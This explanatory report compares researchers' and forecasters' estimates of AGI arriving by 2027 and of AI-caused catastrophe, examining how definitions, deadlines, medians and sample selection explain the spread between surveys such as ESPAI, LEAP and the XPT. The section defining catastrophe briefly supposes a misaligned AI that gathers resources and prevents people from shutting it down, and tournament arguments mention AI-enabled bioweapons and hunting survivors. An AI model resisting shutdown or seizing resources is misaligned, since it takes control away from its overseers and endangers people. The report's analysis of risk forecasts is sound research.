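# Probability estimates of AGI by 2027 and of AI catastrophe: what researchers and forecasters say and why they differ

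## What the estimates measure and who makes them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. For at least ten years, researchers have used surveys, forecasting tournaments and prediction websites to collect estimates of how soon AGI will arrive and how likely AI is to cause a disaster, up to and including human extinction. Individual scientists and the heads of AI companies also publish their own estimates.

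These estimates vary widely. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, whose combined forecast gave a 10% chance by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047, of machines that outperform people at every task. In spring 2026, experts on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey, gave 2050 as their median year for AGI, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) explains why the group changed its forecast. For AI catastrophe, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites estimates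 of 99% from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and effectively zero from the AI researcher Yann LeCun.

Some of this gap is real disagreement about AI, but a good deal of it comes from people answering different questions. Every estimate has an event, a deadline, a condition, and a person or group who made it, and headlines rarely include all four.

### How each part changes the number

Estimates depend on which event people are asked about. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports experts' answers to LEAP's risk questions of May and June 2026. The median expert gives a 62% chance that AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. For a disaster that kills more than 10% of humanity by then, the median answer is between 1% and 5%, depending on how fast AI progresses. Even events that look alike can get very different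 dates. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same question about every *occupation*. The year by which researchers gave this a 50% chance was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations.

The LEAP figures for the death of more than 10% of humanity also show what the deadline and the condition do:

| Condition | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
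| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow AI progress up to 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid AI progress up to 2030 | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant in 2030, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people across cognitive and physical tasks. The risk is five times as high in the rapid scenario for the two later dates and about twelve times as high for 2030. Someone who thought the two scenarios equally likely and ruled out anything in between would give a single estimate of 6% for 2100, and a reader couldn't tell the assumptions behind it.

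Forecasters often put their conditions in a subordinate clause or a footnote. Lifland and colleagues, for example, forecast an automated AI researcher in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development by much. A reader who expects governments to intervene can accept that forecast and still expect a later date.

Estimates also depend on who makes them. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a project that brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger and asked them how likely AI is to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned participants, all specialists, gave 20%. The sceptics, mostly generalist forecasters, gave 0.12%, lower by a factor of more than 160. Both groups considered the same event and deadline, so this gap is much harder to attribute to wording.

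Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) broke down the variation in expert forecasts across all questions in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. About half came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from the uncertainty each expert expressed.

### Definitions of AGI, from easier to harder

Some forecasts of AGI don't define it. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 prediction be scored?"), discusses one from the *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich. The last of the report's nine predictions for the coming year is simply "AGI 2027", and Lee points out that nobody can say in advance what would count as AGI arriving. Other forecasters define AGI, and their definitions can be roughly ordered by how hard they are to meet.

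**Passing a list of tests.** The best-known AGI question on the forecasting website Metaculus requires a system to meet four conditions. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts by 80,000 Hours, criticises them as too strict because they include robotic skills, which lag behind the rest of AI, and too lenient because they omit long independent projects and original scientific insight. A system could therefore meet all four and still be unable to do most remote jobs. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with one well-educated person across a range of cognitive abilities and leaves out physical skills. The paper calls this "human-level AI, not economy-level AI" and warns that it does not directly predict automation, in a passage quoted in the forecasting question *Which events will happen before AGI is released (Hendrycks definition >95%)?*

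**Automating coding.** The AI Futures Project calls this milestone the Automated Coder. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) define it as the point at which the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

**Automating AI research.** The same group considers the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) milestone reached when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team working without AI. Besides coding, an AI researcher has to decide which experiments are worth running and what the results mean.

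**Doing all non-physical work.** LEAP's definition is the most exact. It requires a commercially available system to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A document from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, uses "AGI" to mean AI that automates the vast majority of non-physical work at expert level, including projects that last months. The AI Futures Project sets a higher standard, Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which must be better than top human experts at virtually all non-physical tasks.

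**All work, including physical work.** Grace and colleagues ask about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which is achieved when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They tell respondents to ignore tasks that inherently favor a human, such as jury service, and to consider feasibility, not adoption. Read literally, the definition includes plumbing and surgery, so slow progress in robotics could delay HLMI for years after office work can be automated.

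The step from automating AI research to automating all non-physical work matters most for forecasts about 2027. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, expects this step to be short, because a company with an automated researcher can use it to build better AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, replies that people with later dates usually dispute this. They think AI will also need data from fields outside AI research, which faster AI research does not supply. Two people can therefore agree on when AI research will be automated and still differ by decades on when AGI will arrive.

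Company leaders tend to use looser terms, which are hard to place in this order. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses "powerful AI" to mean AI that matches or exceeds the intellectual abilities of Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* examines this definition. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, defines AGI as human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities.

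### Definitions of catastrophe

Many of the higher estimates of risk are based on the possibility of misaligned AI, which pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. If such a system were more capable than people and could act on its own, it might gather resources and prevent anyone from shutting it down. People could then lose control of their future or lose their lives. Disasters can also come from people misusing AI, or from errors in systems that many lives depend on.

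The lowest threshold in common use is LEAP's 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. An industrial accident or a large cyberattack could reach it. The panel's forecasters most often expected such harm to come from cyberattacks and from AI errors in critical infrastructure.

The word "catastrophic" has no fixed threshold. The University of Queensland (2026) describes a study in which experts rated 24 kinds of risk, with "catastrophic" meaning more than one million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. The experts judged 18 of the 24 more than 10% likely to reach that level if nobody acts over the next five years. The $100 billion cutoff for this study's top category is also LEAP's lowest threshold.

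LEAP's questions define a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. That is over 800 million people, hundreds of times the University of Queensland's figure. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), a 2022 forecasting contest for experts and superforecasters, used nearly the same threshold. From here on, "AI catastrophe" means an event of this size caused by AI.

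Permanent disempowerment is harder to place on a scale of deaths, because humanity might lose control of its future for good while most people go on living, perhaps comfortably. Grace and colleagues combined it with extinction in a single question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the exact wording, and those figures don't show how many respondents had deaths in mind.

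Extinction is the narrowest event these estimates cover. The XPT defined it as a fall in the human population to 5,000 or fewer. *How Likely Is A Catastrophe Or Extinction Level Event?* (2023), a blog post on the tournament, reports that the superforecasters gave a 9% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and a 1% chance of extinction, from all causes combined.

Two looser terms overlap with these thresholds. An existential catastrophe is either extinction or a collapse or loss of control from which humanity never recovers. "P(doom)" is the informal name for a person's probability that AI causes extinction or something comparably bad. It has no fixed definition or time limit, so Yampolskiy's 99% and LeCun's near-zero may be probabilities of slightly different events, although differing definitions could not fully explain a gap that large.

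### Medians, quartiles and "by 2027"

Most forecasts of AGI are probabilities spread over many years. The median is the year by which the forecaster thinks AGI is 50% likely to have arrived, and the quartiles are the equivalent years for 25% and 75%. A conditional probability is the probability of one event assuming that another has happened.

LEAP's AGI forecast from spring 2026 uses all three. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts put the chance of its happening by 2039 at 25%, by 2050 at 50% and by 2065 at 75%. Multiplying by 0.8 to account for the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century gives about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The 50% point then moves from 2050 to the late 2050s, so a headline that reads "experts expect AGI in 2050" omits the condition and gives a date several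 years too early. These adjusted figures are approximate because the originals are medians of separate answers.

A median also gives little information about early dates, so a forecaster with a median of 2033 can still take AGI in 2027 seriously. According to 80,000 Hours, Metaculus forecasters in February 2026 gave AGI a 25% chance by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. If that 25% were spread evenly over the four years from 2026 to 2029, roughly 12% would fall by the end of 2027. The true figure is probably lower, since the chance per year is likely to rise with time, but it is well above zero.

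A forecast's most likely single year, called the mode, can be earlier than its median if the probability peaks soon and has a long tail of later years. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI overtakes people within a few years, caused confusion on this point. In a note added to the scenario in November 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) explain that 2027 was their modal year when they published and that their medians were somewhat later.

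"By 2027" is ambiguous too. It can mean before the year starts or before it ends, and in December 2026 that is the difference between a few weeks and nearly thirteen months. Anthropic's March 2025 forecast of "late 2026 or early 2027" spans the start of the year. In this report, "by 2027" means by the end of 2027 unless a source says otherwise, the same cut-off as "before 2028" in the AI Futures Project's forecast. The 2027 date in the survey by Grace and colleagues is less exact because they didn't ask about that year specifically. They asked for a number of years from the survey date, or for probabilities at fixed intervals such as ten and twenty years, and then fitted curves to the answers.

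The definitions also differ in what must exist by the deadline. An AI that a company finished in late 2027 and kept for its own use could meet the AI Futures Project's definitions, but it would not meet LEAP's, which covers only commercially available systems and requires a majority of the panel to agree.

### The groups

**Machine-learning researchers** are the largest group and the one least selected for a particular view of AGI. Grace and colleagues invited people who had published at six leading AI venues in the previous year, and 15% of those invited took part. These researchers know the technology first-hand. But Grace and colleagues note that they are experts in AI research, not in forecasting it, and that a specialist in one kind of algorithm may have thought little about the field as a whole.

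**AI safety researchers** study how to prevent advanced AI from doing harm, and many have thought about these questions for years. Most chose the work because they already considered the danger serious, so their average risk estimate will be higher than that of AI researchers in general. They probably also expect AGI sooner, since someone who expects it in a hundred years has less reason to make a career of safety research.

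**Superforecasters** were highly accurate in past forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions that resolved within months or a few years. It is uncertain whether that skill carries over to forecasting a new technology over several decades. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it more than AI experts had.

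**Users of forecasting platforms** such as Metaculus choose which questions to answer. The Metaculus AGI question has received nearly 2,000 forecasts. The site's combined forecasts have done well on near-term political and economic events, but people who answer questions about AGI are probably more interested in AI than most people and probably expect more from it.

**Company leaders** see the next generation of AI systems before anyone else, but they also have money to raise and products to sell. Hassabis now expects AGI within two to three years. Murphy and colleagues found that the vast majority of LEAP's forecasts are far more conservative than what the leaders of AI companies say about imminent superintelligence. Todd's comparison makes it difficult to dismiss the leaders as salesmen, because they were only a little too optimistic. What they promised within six months mostly arrived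 within six to eighteen months.

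## Surveys of machine-learning researchers

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is the longest-running survey of AI researchers. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has led it four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2024 results do not seem to have been published yet. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, from October 2025, describes them as "coming soon", but the AI Impacts blog listed none in early January 2026.

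The newest figures are therefore from October 2023, although the paper in which Grace and colleagues report them only appeared in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2025. Forecasts can change a good deal in three years. In the roughly fifteen months between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, researchers' combined forecast for when machines would outperform people at every task moved earlier by thirteen years. It has probably moved again since, so the 2023 figures are best read as a record of what researchers thought then.

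### How ESPAI works

In 2022 the organisers invited recent authors from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and 738 people answered. In 2023 they added three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal (JMLR). They wrote to around 20,000 people, every author whose contact details they could find, and 2,778 answered. Authors from the new venues held similar opinions to those from the original two, so the wider sample does not explain why the forecasts changed.

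The 2023 invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. The organisers paid respondents $50 for about 15 minutes and sent many reminders. They had also tested the questions on people who explained aloud how they understood each one.

To fit more questions into a short survey, the organisers put most of them to a random 5% to 50% of respondents. A given result therefore rests on well under 2,778 people, such as 1,714 for the question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Some critics took the low numbers as a sign that people had skipped the questions about extinction. AI Impacts replies that on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it, and that 95% of those who answered anything reached the last page.

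Each respondent gave three points on a timeline for HLMI. Half of them gave the number of years until its probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave its probability after fixed intervals, usually ten, twenty and fifty years, a format that tends to produce later dates. Grace and colleagues then fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three points. This is a family of curves often used for waiting times, with a long tail of late dates. The fitted curve gives a probability Fᵢ(t) that, in respondent i's view, HLMI arrives within t years. The combined forecast is the plain average of all the curves:

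F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

The published 50% date is the year in which this average reaches 50%. A typical respondent might give a different date, and a different probability for 2027 than the published 10%. The average would be 10% if everyone said 10%, but also if one person in ten were certain and the rest ruled it out. The answers varied widely, so a minority who gave very early dates probably account for much of the 10%, and the typical researcher's own figure for 2027 was probably lower.

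The 2027 figure is also weak because respondents who worked with fixed intervals usually gave no probability for any date before 2033, ten years after the survey. Their contribution to the figure depends on the shape of the gamma curve between the survey date and their first answer, and a different family of curves could give a different number. Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the 2023 data in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* The code is public, so others can apply their own methods to the same answers.

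### Dates for human-level AI

Since 2016 Grace and colleagues have asked separately about HLMI, which covers every task, and the "full automation of labour", which covers every occupation.

| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The HLMI date hardly moved in the six years to 2022, then jumped between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included ChatGPT's release. The date for a 10% chance of HLMI moved less, from 2029 to 2027. The claim that researchers give AGI a 10% chance by 2027 is true only for the HLMI question. For full automation of labour, the combined forecast did not reach 10% until 2037, so researchers put the chance by 2027 well below 10%.

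Researchers changed their minds much less about particular tasks. The 2022 and 2023 surveys had 32 tasks in common, such as folding laundry and transcribing speech. On average, the date at which a task had a 50% chance of being feasible moved one year earlier, and for 11 of the 32 it moved later. The thirteen-year jump for HLMI may therefore reflect a change of mood more than a reassessment of what AI can do. But part of the contrast arises because researchers in 2023 expected most of the tasks within ten years, which left little room for the dates to move earlier.

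Grace and colleagues also estimated the date indirectly. They asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they started working in it, then extrapolated from that rate. The median projection reached human level in 19 years, or about 2042, which is close to the 24 years respondents gave when asked about HLMI directly. The projection assumes a constant rate, but 60% of respondents said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field, and only 17% said it had been faster in the first half. Allowing for that acceleration would bring the date forward.

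The survey also asked about the argument that once AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster in under five years. The median respondent gave this argument about an even chance of being broadly correct. Respondents were more cautious when asked about specific dates. The median probability that AI would be vastly better than people in every profession was 10% two years after HLMI and 60% thirty years after. In *AI 2027* and similar scenarios, that step takes a few years at most. Researchers and the forecasters with the earliest dates therefore disagree partly about how quickly AI would improve itself, and would still do so if they agreed on when HLMI arrives.

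### Estimates of disaster

Everyone who completed the 2023 survey was asked two questions about disaster. One was about the chance of "extremely bad outcomes (e.g. human extinction)" from HLMI, and the median answer was 5%. The other was about extinction or permanent disempowerment. Each respondent saw one of its three versions, one of which set a 100-year limit. The median answer was 5% for two versions and 10% for the other. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance.

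The mean estimate was much higher than the median. The 1,321 researchers who answered the version of the question with no time limit or further condition gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a study of an audience at Harvard University.

The mean is higher than the median because the answers are skewed. Half of the respondents gave answers between 0 and 5%, which together contribute at most 2.5 percentage points to the mean. The other half must therefore average between 27% and 32%, depending on how close the lower answers were to zero. This means that a large group of researchers think disaster is unlikely and another large group think it is a serious possibility. The median is the middle researcher's answer, while the mean gives every answer equal weight and can be raised a lot by a small number of very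 high ones.

Many respondents took both very good and very bad outcomes seriously. In 2023, 68% thought good outcomes from HLMI more likely than bad ones, but 48% of that group, or about a third of all respondents, still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Among those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance.

None of these figures is specific to the next few years. Most versions of the question set no deadline, so a researcher who answered 5% may have been thinking of the 2080s. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a University of Queensland study of 24 AI risks, surveyed 272 experts, who thought several of the risks were at least 10% likely to become catastrophic by 2030 even if people take practical steps to reduce them. Those estimates can't be compared with ESPAI's 5% because the study uses a lower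 threshold for catastrophe, which a financial loss of $100 billion would meet.

### Who answered and who did not

About 15% of the people whom Grace and colleagues contacted in 2023 took part. If they were unusually worried about AI, the risk figures are too high. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also argues that the survey overstates the risk. It cites critics who object to the framing of the questions and to the survey's funding. One of them, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, declined to take part after reading the questions.

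AI Impacts argues that 15% is a normal response rate. It cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median rate was 26%, but the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was only about 10%. This is a fair point, but a sample with a normal response rate can still be biased if the people who didn't respond think differently from those who did.

AI Impacts has better evidence on that point. Among respondents who said they had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, the median probability of extinction or disempowerment was 5%, the same as for the whole sample. These respondents are unlikely to have joined the survey out of concern about the subject. Only 10.3% of respondents said the topic had been a particular interest of theirs, which roughly limits the share of AI safety researchers in the sample. Safety researchers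 therefore can't be the reason the median is 5%. They could still be raising the mean, which is sensitive to high answers, and AI Impacts defends only the median.

The opposite problem is that people like Dietterich don't respond because they dislike the questions. AI Impacts mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that they might be 10% of non-respondents, but thinks the true share is probably lower. At 10%, they would make up about 8.5% of everyone invited. If all of them would have answered zero and the remaining non-respondents resemble the people who answered, the median for the whole group would fall at about the 45th percentile of the actual answers, which AI Impacts says is still 5%. The mean would drop from 16.2% to about 15%. The headline figures would therefore change little, although the assumption about the remaining non-respondents is hard to check.

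People could also have left after seeing what the survey was about. Around 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any. They could see only the first three pages, and human extinction first comes up on the third, so that topic could have put off only some of them.

The organisers found some differences between those who answered and those who didn't. Women responded at about two-thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they were only about a tenth of the people invited. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia responded at 84% of the average rate. As a group they expected HLMI sooner and gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment, so correcting for their lower response rate would make the HLMI forecasts earlier and the risk estimates higher.

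The Harvard study shows how large the effect of self-selection might be. The organisers of a public event on AI risk asked the audience a similar question beforehand. The median answer was in the 40–60% range and the mean was 50.5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the difference from ESPAI partly to who chose to attend. It also lists differences in wording and answer format, and the two years of AI progress between the surveys. If ESPAI had mainly attracted people like that audience, a median as low as 5% would be very unlikely.

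The complaint about funding is harder to judge from outside. AI Impacts says that money for this work has been easy to find, so it has little reason to please any one funder, and that it spends much of the money on payments meant to reduce bias. There is more concrete evidence against the complaint about framing. Half of the respondents saw questions about everyday harms such as misinformation and inequality before the survey mentioned extinction, and the medians were similar across the different risk questions.

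### Quick answers from people who do not forecast

Even a representative sample of AI researchers can be wrong about the future. Most are not trained forecasters, and they may know little about economics, politics or the supply of computer chips, all of which affect when AGI arrives and how dangerous it is. They also had about fifteen minutes for the whole survey, less time than professional forecasters would spend on one question about extinction.

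AI Impacts concedes that there is little reason to think the forecasts highly reliable and calls them rough estimates, but it defends the survey on two grounds. First, the survey shows that some people who work in AI worry about extinction, though others used to say that nobody did. Second, governments have to act on some guess about the future, and AI Impacts thinks it better to use the guesses of many informed people than the unstated guesses of whoever happens to advise them.

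The first defence is sound, and it requires only that many researchers sincerely hold the view, not that they forecast well. The second has weakened because governments can now also consult panels of experts and trained forecasters who spend more time on these questions.

Another worry is that people who rarely work with probabilities might answer "5%" to mean "very unlikely" when a more careful answer would be one in ten thousand. The finding that eases concern about bias in the AI Impacts surveys adds to this worry. If researchers who have barely thought about the subject give the same median as everyone else, 5% may partly be the number people choose when they have no considered view. But this can't explain the higher answers. Between 38% and 51% of respondents gave 10% or more, and it's difficult to see why someone who thought the danger negligible would write 10%, let alone 30%.

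For AGI by 2027, respondents' lack of time and forecasting experience probably matters more than bias in the sample. The two questions about human-level AI describe nearly the same event, yet the answers put it almost seventy years apart, which suggests that many respondents had no settled timeline in mind. ESPAI is better evidence of how opinion in the field varies and how it changes between surveys than of when human-level AI will arrive.

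### Other surveys of AI researchers

A larger survey by a team at University College London gave a different impression. The team asked over 4,000 AI researchers in more than 90 countries an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports the team's conclusion that the survey suggests researchers are not concerned about this threat. AI Impacts points out that only 4% of the people contacted took part, and that the team did not make clear its criteria for choosing whom to contact.

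The two surveys conflict less than their headlines suggest. A researcher can think extinction 5% likely and still name misinformation as the biggest worry, because misinformation is already here. More than half of ESPAI's respondents thought that substantial or extreme concern was warranted about AI increasing misinformation, boosting authoritarian control and worsening inequality. Open-ended questions show what is on people's minds, so respondents may not mention an unlikely disaster even if they take it seriously. Asking for a probability, however, produces a number even from people who had never considered the matter.

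The London survey also covered AGI, though without dates. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 51% of the researchers thought AGI inevitable. Those who did were more likely than the others to favour fast development and to see more benefits than risks. At least among researchers in general, people who expect AGI don't always fear it.

In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), whose annual conference is one of ESPAI's six venues, published a survey of 475 people on the future of the field. Of those who answered the question, 76% thought that scaling up current AI approaches, which means training the same kinds of model with more computing power and data, was unlikely or very unlikely to lead to AGI.

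Sceptics often cite this figure against early dates for AGI, and it is some evidence against them. Someone who agrees with the 76% and still expects AGI by the end of 2027 has to believe that researchers will find whatever is missing within about a year, or have found it already. But the question gave no date, and a person can doubt scaling and still expect new methods soon. It's also unclear what "current approaches" covers, because developers keep changing how they train models. By 2026 a respondent could reasonably have counted some of those changes as new methods and others as more of the same. The AAAI's members include many people who work on logic, planning and robotics and have never depended on large language models, which may make them more doubtful than people who build them.

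The newest survey, from London, is about policy. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on 7 November 2026 that more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems. About four in ten opposed developing AI as fast as possible, and 29% were in favour. In 2023, Grace and colleagues had found disagreement about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity.

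The apparent move towards caution across these surveys may reflect differences in their questions and samples. Opposing development "as fast as possible" is a much milder position than wanting it to stop. The November result also can't be converted into a probability of disaster, because researchers could want a slowdown for different reasons. One might put the risk of extinction at 5% and consider that too high, while another might rule out extinction but worry about job losses or cyberattacks.

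## Panels that question AI experts and superforecasters together

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, puts the same questions to AI experts and superforecasters, asks them to explain their reasoning, and pays them partly for accuracy. This process is slower than the AI Impacts surveys, in which respondents had about fifteen minutes and earned the same fee whatever they answered. The institute's first large project of this kind, the XPT, ran from June to October 2022. LEAP began in June 2025 and is still running.

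The XPT forecasts predate ChatGPT, so they are not a reliable guide to current opinion. They still show how far apart the two groups were on AI and how little a long debate narrowed the gap.

### The 2022 tournament

The XPT's 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI or on other global dangers such as nuclear war and pandemics. Over four stages of forecasting and discussion, they explained their forecasts in writing and revised them while working in teams. Each team also wrote a summary of its members' arguments. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, counted 59 questions and recalls that the organisers wanted everyone to concentrate on at least 15 of them. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes his account at length.

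Accuracy is hard to reward on a question about extinction, because nobody would be left to collect a prize if it happened, and few participants will be alive in 2100 even if it doesn't. For dates after 2030, the organisers therefore used "reciprocal scoring", in which each forecaster also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would answer and earned more for predicting well. The organisers also gave prizes for good written arguments.

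Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports these medians:

| Event and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction caused by AI, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

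The experts' median probability of catastrophe by 2100 is nearly six times the superforecasters', and their median for extinction is about eight times theirs. The ratios for 2030 are far larger, at 35 for catastrophe and 200 for extinction, but both groups thought either outcome very unlikely by then. The expert medians are rough because only about 30 AI experts answered these questions.

The AI extinction figures are easy to confuse with the tournament's figures for extinction from all causes. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the research director of the Forecasting Research Institute at one point recalls the AI extinction figures as 6% for experts and 1% for superforecasters. Those are the all-cause medians in the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. For a catastrophe from any cause by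 2100, the medians were 20% for experts and 9% for superforecasters.

Superforecasters put the probability of a catastrophe by 2100 at 4% for nuclear weapons and about 2% for AI. But they thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause human extinction. Astral Codex Ten suggests that this is because some people in bunkers or on remote islands would survive a nuclear war, whereas a hostile AI could search for them. When the organisers asked where an extra $10,000 or 100 extra researchers should go, both groups gave AI the largest share.

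### Four months of argument

The organisers hoped each side would learn from the other. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that after four months of discussion neither side had materially changed the other's views. They say this would be puzzling if participants had been weighing evidence methodically, but less so if they were looking for support for their existing beliefs on questions that would not be resolved soon enough to prove them wrong. They also found that the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

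Participants offer more ordinary explanations. McCluskey thought the organisers had spread the discussion over too many questions, and would rather have argued about a few central ones, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. Many of the superforecasters he met suspected that recent progress was the kind of hype that had led to disappointment before. Other participants, commenting on the institute's announcement, describe teams of about a dozen mostly anonymous users and waits of more than a week for a reply. Live conversation would plausibly have worked better. But the institute went back to a few forecasters in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and Astral Codex Ten reports that they mostly kept their views.

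In their written arguments, the teams disagreed about what an advanced AI could do as well as when it would exist. Forecasters who gave low estimates pointed to the logistical difficulty of killing people in remote places, and expected humans to defend themselves and keep AI away from critical systems. Those who gave higher estimates listed possible means, such as biological weapons and attacks on supply chains, and argued that an AI might need to succeed only once.

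The organisers' survey after the tournament roughly separates those two disagreements by asking for the probability of extinction if AGI arrives by 2070. Among those who answered, this assumption raised the median probability of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1% for superforecasters and from 2% to 6% for AI experts. The ratio between the two groups' medians fell from about nine to six, so doubts about whether AGI would arrive explain only a small part of the gap. For extinction by 2200, under the same assumption, the medians were 3% for superforecasters and 7% for experts, so much of the gap concerned how long after AGI a disaster might come. The samples were small (21 to 23 experts), and the follow-up question defined extinction less carefully than the original.

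Superforecasters and AI experts were about equally accurate on the near-term questions that have since resolved, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The reciprocal scores seem to favour the superforecasters, who guessed other people's forecasts better than the experts did, but their advantage came entirely from guessing the answers of other superforecasters, a fairly small community whose members have discussed forecasts with each other for years. High scorers in both groups also tended to give lower risks. Among AI experts, the top fifth, only five people, gave a median of 3% for AI catastrophe by 2100, a quarter of the figure for all AI experts. Reciprocal scoring may also favour people with typical opinions, who can more easily imagine what a typical participant would say.

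The experts who took part may also have been unusually worried. Readers commenting on the announcement quote two figures from the full tournament report. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. And 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Experts who gave up months of free time to debate global catastrophe probably already considered it a serious possibility.

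### How LEAP differs

LEAP's organisers tried to recruit people a government would be likely to consult about AI. They invited highly cited computer scientists, economists who study technology, people who had worked on leading AI models, and researchers at policy institutes such as RAND and Brookings. By November 2025, when Murphy and colleagues described the panel, 339 experts had completed at least one survey. Of these, 119 worked on policy, 76 were computer scientists, 76 worked in the AI industry and 68 were economists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public also answer the same questions.

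Fewer than one in ten of the roughly 4,000 experts on the organisers' lists took part, a lower rate than the 15% in the AI Impacts survey. Participants were more likely than invitees to have ties to effective altruism (28% against 14%) and less likely to work at a top AI company (8% against 18%). Murphy and colleagues gave less weight to the overrepresented groups and more to the underrepresented ones, which hardly changed the main results. This suggests that the high share of participants with ties to effective altruism did not skew the results much. Reweighting can't correct for differences that nobody recorded, such as how much a person already enjoyed speculating about AI.

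Each survey has five or six questions. The median expert spends 44 minutes on it, or about eight minutes a question, and the median superforecaster spends 90 minutes. The true times may be longer, because the timer stops when someone leaves the page to look something up. Experts earn $2,000 for a full year and superforecasters earn $1,000. The organisers also award prizes for accuracy and for good written explanations.

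These panels can pay for accuracy only if they define a correct answer beforehand, and exact criteria sometimes exclude events that seem to qualify. In spring 2026, panelists forecast when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds, and their median answer was 2030. On 12 June, two days after that survey closed, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. The suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released the models.

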